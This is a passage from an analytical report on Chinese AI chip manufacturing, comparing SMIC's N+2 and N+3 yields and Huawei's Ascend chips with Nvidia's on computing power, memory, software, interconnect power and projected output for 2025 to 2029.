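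The table applies the formula to three Huawei dies. The two values of D are illustrative, not measurements of any SMIC process. The number of dies per wafer allows for those lost at the round edge.

| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield at D = 0.1 | Yield at D = 0.5 | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 (phone) | 140 mm² | about 450 | 87% | 50% | 390 or 223 |
| Ascend 950 (AI) | 400 mm² | about 143 | 67% | 14% | 96 or 19 |
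| Ascend 910C (AI) | 665 mm² | about 80 | 51% | 4% | 41 or 3 |

If defects rise from 0.1 to 0.5 per cm², Huawei gets 43% fewer working phone chips and 93% fewer working dies for its Ascend 910C, which needs two working dies per chip.

The formula probably underestimates how many large dies work. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more of the wafer clean, and designers of AI chips can include spare circuits so that a chip still works with its faulty circuits switched off.

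### Published estimates of yield and cost

Most published yields for N+2 are for AI chips. AcademicJobs' *Chinese Scientists Achieve Breakthrough*, an article on a recruitment website, reports that the yield of the Ascend 910C rose from about 20% to nearly 40%. The Morgan Stanley snippet gives a forecast of 30% for SMIC's AI chips by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report of about 20% for the largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips. These figures fall in a similar range, but none comes from SMIC. Reuters reported in March 2026 that analysts still considered SMIC's 7 nm yields weak.

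A chipmaker with such yields could still have a healthy business in phone chips. By the formula, a 20% yield on a 665 mm² die implies 0.24 defects per cm², and 40% implies 0.14. At those defect densities, a phone chip, being smaller, would yield 71% or 82%. Reports of 20% and 70% yields can therefore both be true of the same process, so a yield figure is hard to interpret without the die size.

The evidence for N+3 is weaker. In March 2025, TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) repeated a claim by the website Wccftech that SMIC's 5 nm-class wafers could cost up to 50% more than TSMC's and yield a third as many good chips. Together, these figures would make each working chip up to 4.5 times as expensive. But the same report said the Ascend 910C was made on this process, while other accounts say it was made on N+2.

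Four months later, a tipster claimed yields of 60 to 70%, which others disputed (Sohail, *SMIC’s Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range*). If that range applied to phone-sized dies, the equivalent yield for the Ascend 950's dies would be 23 to 36%. Both claims were made before anyone had found N+3 in a product.

Ahmad and Wagner give no yield or price, but they examined the chip itself and concluded that N+3 does not match TSMC's N6 on cost or maturity, because it needs much more multi-patterning.

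### Can N+3 make data-centre chips?

In March 2026, TechInsights judged in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips. The firm expected low yields on dies much larger than a phone chip's, because of the limits of DUV and the newness of the process. It thought China might continue out of national pride, without commercial success.

Designers can avoid very large dies by joining smaller ones with advanced packaging. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (May 2026) argued that this would give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes. At 0.5 defects per cm², a wafer of 800 mm² dies produces about one working die. A wafer of 400 mm² dies produces 19, enough for nine two-die chips with the same total area. Yield improves because the manufacturer can test the dies before packaging, discard the bad ones and pair the good ones.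 At 0.1 defects per cm², the gain is proportionally much smaller, from about 29 chips to 48.

Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably cut its dies from about 665 mm² in the Ascend 910C to about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950 to improve yield. Packaging causes further losses, because a failure at that stage can waste two good dies and the memory beside them.

Epoch AI also says that the Ascend 950 is made on N+3 and that the first version was in mass production in early 2026. If so, Huawei was already using N+3 for data-centre chips when TechInsights called it unviable. TechInsights may still be right about the economics, because Huawei cannot legally order from TSMC and so has reason to accept yields that a company with a choice of foundries would reject.

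### Competition for SMIC's wafers

Huawei's phone chips compete with its AI chips for the same production lines. Patel and colleagues found that only a fairly small share of SMIC's advanced capacity went to Ascend in 2025, because smaller phone dies made better business sense. They calculated that making millions of Ascend dies a month would take at most 20,000 wafers a month, and expected memory rather than wafers to limit Huawei's output. Epoch AI also treats memory as the limit in its estimates for 2026.

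Other designers have more trouble getting wafers. Liang and Li (2026) consider SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability, in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*. Cambricon planned to make about 500,000 chips in 2026, up from roughly 142,000 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production*. At a yield of 20%, SMIC has to make five dies for every one Cambricon can use.

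More capacity may come from outside SMIC. The Financial Times described three plants dedicated to Huawei's AI chips, the first due to start by the end of 2025 and the others in 2026. Once fully equipped, the three could produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. SemiAnalysis believes Huawei owns and runs the plants, which would free SMIC's lines for customers such as Cambricon.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry group, is also preparing to make 7 nm chips. Reuters reported that its foundry arm Huali, or HLMC, planned to reach a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026 at a Shanghai plant that makes 22 and 28 nm chips. Huawei was helping, and the Chinese chip designer Biren was using the line for a prototype.

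Reuters could not establish how Hua Hong had obtained the technology. Three months later, Ahmad and Wagner wrote that SMIC was licensing both N+2 and N+3 to HLMC because the government had told it to, though they named no source. A licence would spare HLMC much of the development work, but its engineers would still have to raise yields on their own machines. Licensing would also weaken sanctions aimed at SMIC alone, since a second company would know how to run the processes.

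## How do Chinese AI chips compare with Nvidia's?

Huawei's strongest AI chip on sale, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and less than a quarter as many as Nvidia's current B300. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI accelerators (processors for training and running AI models), and TSMC makes them. Huawei also produces far fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will supply less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. SMIC's process explains only part of Huawei's shortfall.

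AI chips calculate faster when numbers are stored in fewer bits, so a comparison has to use the same number format for every chip. The table shows speeds for FP8, an 8-bit format, in petaflops (PFLOPS). One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.

| Chip | Available | FP8 (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | none (0.78 at 16 bits) | 128 | 3.2 | not found |
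| Huawei Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1 | 128 (112 as sold) | 1.6 (1.4 as sold) | 600 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | September 2026 | 1 | 144 | 4 | not found |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | planned, early 2027 | 2 | 288 | 9.6 | not found |
| Huawei Ascend 960PR | planned, mid-2027 | 2 | 192 | 2.4 | not found |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 0.3 | 96 | 4 | 400 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 2 | 80 | 3.35 | 700 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 2 | 141 | 4.8 | 700 |
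| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 4.5 | 288 | 8 | up to 1,400 |
| Nvidia Rubin | late 2026 | about 17 | 288 | 22 | not found |

All these figures were announced or calculated from announced figures, and none was independently measured. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), a speech by Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, gives the 950 specifications. It also gives 300 PFLOPS for a 384-chip system, and dividing that by 384 produces the 910C's figure. The 950PR's "as sold" figures describe the Atlas 350 card, which according to TrendForce has less memory and bandwidth than Huawei had announced. The 960 figures come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

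Chinese companies cannot buy the B300 directly. Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 to comply with American export limits, and the 950DT matches or beats it in every column where both have a figure. The H200 would be a harder competitor, but ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) mentioned new bans in November that covered H200 deliveries.

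The same article shows that the 950DT has shipped. Huawei and China Telecom started a cluster in Shanghai in September with room for 1,024 of the chips, and another began operating in Shantou in November.

### How much of the gap comes from the process?

Nikkei's sources, whom TrendForce cites, agree with Epoch AI that SMIC makes the 950 on N+3. Neither account refers to a teardown.

Nvidia's H100 is a useful comparison for Huawei's 950 because it has almost the same amount of silicon, with a single die of 814 mm² against the 950's two dies of about 400 mm² each. TSMC makes the H100 on a 5 nm-class process, which fits about 22% more transistors into each square millimetre than SMIC's N+3. But the H100 has twice the computing power. After accounting for density, the remaining factor of about 1.6 must come from clock speed, circuit design and the share of each die that does arithmetic. Huawei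 gave some of the 950's area to circuits that make the chip easier to program.

The process also affects clock speed, because a chip that uses more energy per calculation reaches its heat limit at a lower speed. If the Atlas 350 delivers the full 1 PFLOPS announced for the 950PR, it performs 1.7 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 2.8 trillion for the H100. A data centre with a fixed power supply would then get about 40% less computing from the Huawei cards. Chip design also affects efficiency, so these figures don't measure the process alone.

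Finally, Nvidia can use more silicon. The B300 joins two dies, each close to the largest that a lithography machine can print (about 850 mm²), so it has roughly twice the silicon of Huawei's 950. Huawei could also build larger packages, but SMIC's yields make large dies expensive.

### TSMC's dies in the 910C

The 910C is a poor guide to SMIC's abilities because TSMC made many of its dies. TechInsights (2025) finished its first analysis of the chip in August 2025. It found dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*. TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had examined in October 2024, and that TSMC had since stopped making and selling it.

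Huawei obtained the TSMC dies despite export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. SMIC has also made 910C dies, so the chip's performance could reflect either foundry's work.

For the 950, Huawei had to rely much more on SMIC, and it cut the dies from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm², reducing the total silicon per chip by 40%. Epoch AI measures chips in H100-equivalents, their computing power divided by an H100's. By this measure, a 910C counts as 0.79 and a 950 as 0.51. This overstates the 910C's relative performance, because the chip doesn't support the 8-bit format FP8 and has to be compared at 16 bits.

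Huawei's 950 is less powerful than the 910C, but Huawei probably gets more total performance from each wafer with it. If 20% of the 910C's 665 mm² dies work, which is the low end of published estimates, about 38% of the 950's 400 mm² dies would work at the same defect density. A wafer would then yield either 16 good 910C dies, enough for eight chips with the combined performance of about 6 H100s, or 54 good 950 dies, enough for 27 chips with the combined performance of about 14 H100s.

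### Memory and software

An accelerator also has to fetch data fast enough to keep its circuits busy. Most use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make the latest kinds, and American controls have cut off sales to China since the start of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks before then and will run out in 2026. According to Notebookcheck, Huawei was reportedly getting more by removing HBM from products that had been loosely assembled so that the memory could be taken out.

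China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only starting to produce HBM in volume, which is probably why Huawei split the 950 into two versions with the same processor dies. An AI model first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill that takes a lot of computation. It then generates the answer piece by piece, a stage called decode that requires reading large amounts of memory for every piece. The 950PR is for prefill and has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei calls its memory a low-cost HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the ordinary memory in phones. Huawei puts the scarce, faster memory in the 950DT, which is for decode and training.

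Huawei comes closer to Nvidia on bandwidth than on computing power. Epoch AI assumed prices of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the two chips offer equal bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers 3.4 times the FP4 (4-bit) computing power per dollar. Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If $20,000 was about right before the increase, the B300 now also offers 60% more bandwidth per dollar.

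Software widens the gap. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's CUDA software, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers on site, but went back to Nvidia without completing a training run. Software can make a large difference even on the same hardware. In a test cited by Epoch AI, one Nvidia system produced nearly five times as much output with one program for running models as with another.

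The software gap could close without new machines, unlike the process gap. Huawei promised to publish most of CANN's code by the end of 2025, and Chinese developers who are short of Nvidia chips have a strong reason to improve it. Leading Chinese laboratories still train their models mostly on Nvidia chips and run the finished models on domestic ones.

### Linking weaker chips together

Xu concedes that a single Huawei chip lags behind Nvidia's because Huawei cannot use TSMC, as China Daily reports. Huawei's answer is to link more chips. Its Atlas 900 system, also known as CloudMatrix 384, connects 384 of the 910C. Nvidia's comparable system of the time, the GB200 NVL72, connects 72 chips of its Blackwell generation. SemiAnalysis estimated the electricity use of both in 2025:

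| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Computing power at 16 bits | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 1.7 |
| Electricity | about 560 kW | about 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Electricity per PFLOPS | about 1.9 kW | about 0.8 kW | 2.3 |

Huawei's system is more powerful than Nvidia's but uses 2.3 times as much electricity for the same calculation. China can cope with higher electricity use more easily than with a shortage of chips, provided it has enough power stations. Part of the extra electricity powers the optical connections between Huawei's 16 racks. Nvidia keeps its 72 chips in one rack, where copper cables are enough.

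Huawei has since reduced the power used by the links between chips. Its Atlas 960E, announced in September 2026, connects 4,096 chips with a new kind of optical part. newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), a Huawei press release, puts the saving at over 550 kW, or more than 130 W per chip, so conventional links would have used a lot of power.

The Atlas 950 is larger still, with up to 8,192 950DT chips. Xu claimed it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin system and 56.8 times as many processors. The 56.8 figure counts each die inside Nvidia's chips separately but counts Huawei's chips whole. If Nvidia's chips are also counted whole, Huawei uses 114 times as many.

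Total computing power also overstates what such a large system can do. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time. The Atlas 950 arranges its 8,192 chips in racks of 64 and groups of 1,024, and data crossing between groups has to share links, so software must keep most of the traffic local. Some models suit this, especially those made of many small "experts" that can be spread over many chips. But Huawei has not published measurements of how well the network handles heavier traffic, and Epoch AI found too little evidence from real use to judge.

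Customers are buying the systems anyway. Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 of the 910C systems, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). That would be up to 384,000 chips. Huawei is also deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 accelerators, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026).

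### Yearly output

A year's production of computing power depends on wafers, yield and the performance of each chip:

computing power = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip × performance per chip

Morgan Stanley's estimate of 7,000 wafers a month for AI chips in 2025 comes to 84,000 a year. If SMIC used them all for the 950, with about 143 dies on each, the result would depend heavily on yield:

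| Yield of 400 mm² dies | Good dies per wafer | Chips per year | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 19 | 0.8 million | 0.4 million | 2% |
| 38% | 54 | 2.3 million | 1.2 million | 5% |
| 58% | 82 | 3.4 million | 1.7 million | 8% |

The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate of 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia. None of the rows account for packaging losses or whether Huawei can get enough memory.

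Epoch AI bases its estimate on memory supply instead. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026: 750,000 of the 950PR, 430,000 of the 910C using stockpiled and smuggled HBM, and 320,000 of the 950DT. Together they equal 880,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.8% of Nvidia's output, and the share is at most 6% across Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI acknowledges that its smuggling estimate is speculative, but only a small part of the total depends on it.

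Whether SMIC's wafer supply limits production of the 950 depends on the yield. Epoch AI's forecast includes 1.07 million of these chips, which need 2.14 million good dies. At a yield of 38%, that takes about 3,300 wafers a month, well within Morgan Stanley's figure, so memory is the limit. At 14%, it takes about 9,400, and SMIC would have to supply more wafers. Nobody outside the companies knows N+3's yield on these dies, so the claim that memory is the only bottleneck is uncertain.

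Epoch AI estimates 800,000 Huawei Ascend chips for 2025, against 4.5 million from Nvidia, but doesn't give shares of computing power for that year. If all the Ascends were 910Cs and most of the Nvidia chips were Blackwells, each with the computing power of about 2.3 H100s, Huawei's share was around 6 to 8%. It was lower if many of the Ascends were older models. Notebookcheck, drawing on SemiAnalysis, gives 653,000 for the 910C alone, which is compatible with Epoch AI's total. It expected about a million 910Cs in 2026, equivalent to 790,000 H100s. That is close to Epoch AI's total for 2026, although Epoch AI expects most of the chips to be 950s.

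The estimates for later years are much lower mainly because they leave out the stockpile, smuggling and the 950PR, which together account for most of Huawei's 2026 production. Using only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and could stay around 1% through 2028. Because of these omissions, actual output in 2027 should be above 1% of Nvidia's, but it will likely be well below the 2025 share, since the stockpile will be gone and Nvidia will be selling mostly stronger chips.

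In the same Chinese-HBM scenario, Huawei's share measured by memory bandwidth rises from 1.4% in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Epoch AI expects growing Chinese production to shrink Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM from 73 times to 11 times, which more than offsets a threefold rise in Nvidia's bandwidth per gigabyte relative to Huawei's.

### The faster roadmap of September 2026

In September 2026, Huawei brought forward its next chips, the 960DT by three quarters and the 960PR by one, according to *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026), a report on the company's annual conference.

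| Chip | Plan in September 2025 | Plan in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 960 | late 2027: 2 PFLOPS at FP8, 4 at FP4 | 960DT, early 2027: 2 and 4; 960PR, third quarter of 2027: 2 and 8 |
| 970 | late 2028: 4 and 8 | 2028: 3.6 and 14 |
| 980 | not announced | 2029: 7.2 and 28 |

The improvement is almost entirely in FP4, which is useful mainly for running models. The 970's FP8 figure has actually fallen slightly.

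Epoch AI made its forecast before the change. It expected Huawei to come close to Nvidia's B200, a late-2024 chip, only with the 970 in late 2028, a lag of about four years. The 960PR should now reach the 970's 8 PFLOPS at FP4 more than a year earlier, which would cut the lag on that measure to about three years. The four-year estimate still holds at FP8. Nvidia's Rubin, which went into production before the 960PR, offers about 35 PFLOPS at FP4, more than four times the 960PR's planned figure.

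An earlier launch will not necessarily raise total output either. The 960DT has twice the computing power of the 950DT but also twice the memory, so a given supply of HBM yields the same amount of FP8 computing with either chip. The 960PR would help more, because it does 2.7 times as much FP4 work per gigabyte as the 950PR.

### Can China manage without parity?

Chinese companies do not need the world's best chip if they can get enough adequate ones. The work of running a finished model for many users divides easily among weaker chips, and no foreign government can stop a domestic supplier from delivering. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models. Xu says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), but this is Huawei's own claim, and export controls have removed much of the competition.

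*China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, argues more broadly that after years of sustained investment, China is advancing along the whole supply chain, from equipment and materials to chip design and packaging. But the economist Liu Gang, quoted in the article, says China still lags in advanced manufacturing and warns that clever chip designs are not enough if production cannot keep up.

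The argument is weakest on supply. DeepSeek's order alone equals half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeds supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). It planned instead to offer foreign customers a cloud service from the end of November (TechNode, 2026, *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service*). The Shantou cluster already processes foreign users' data inside China.
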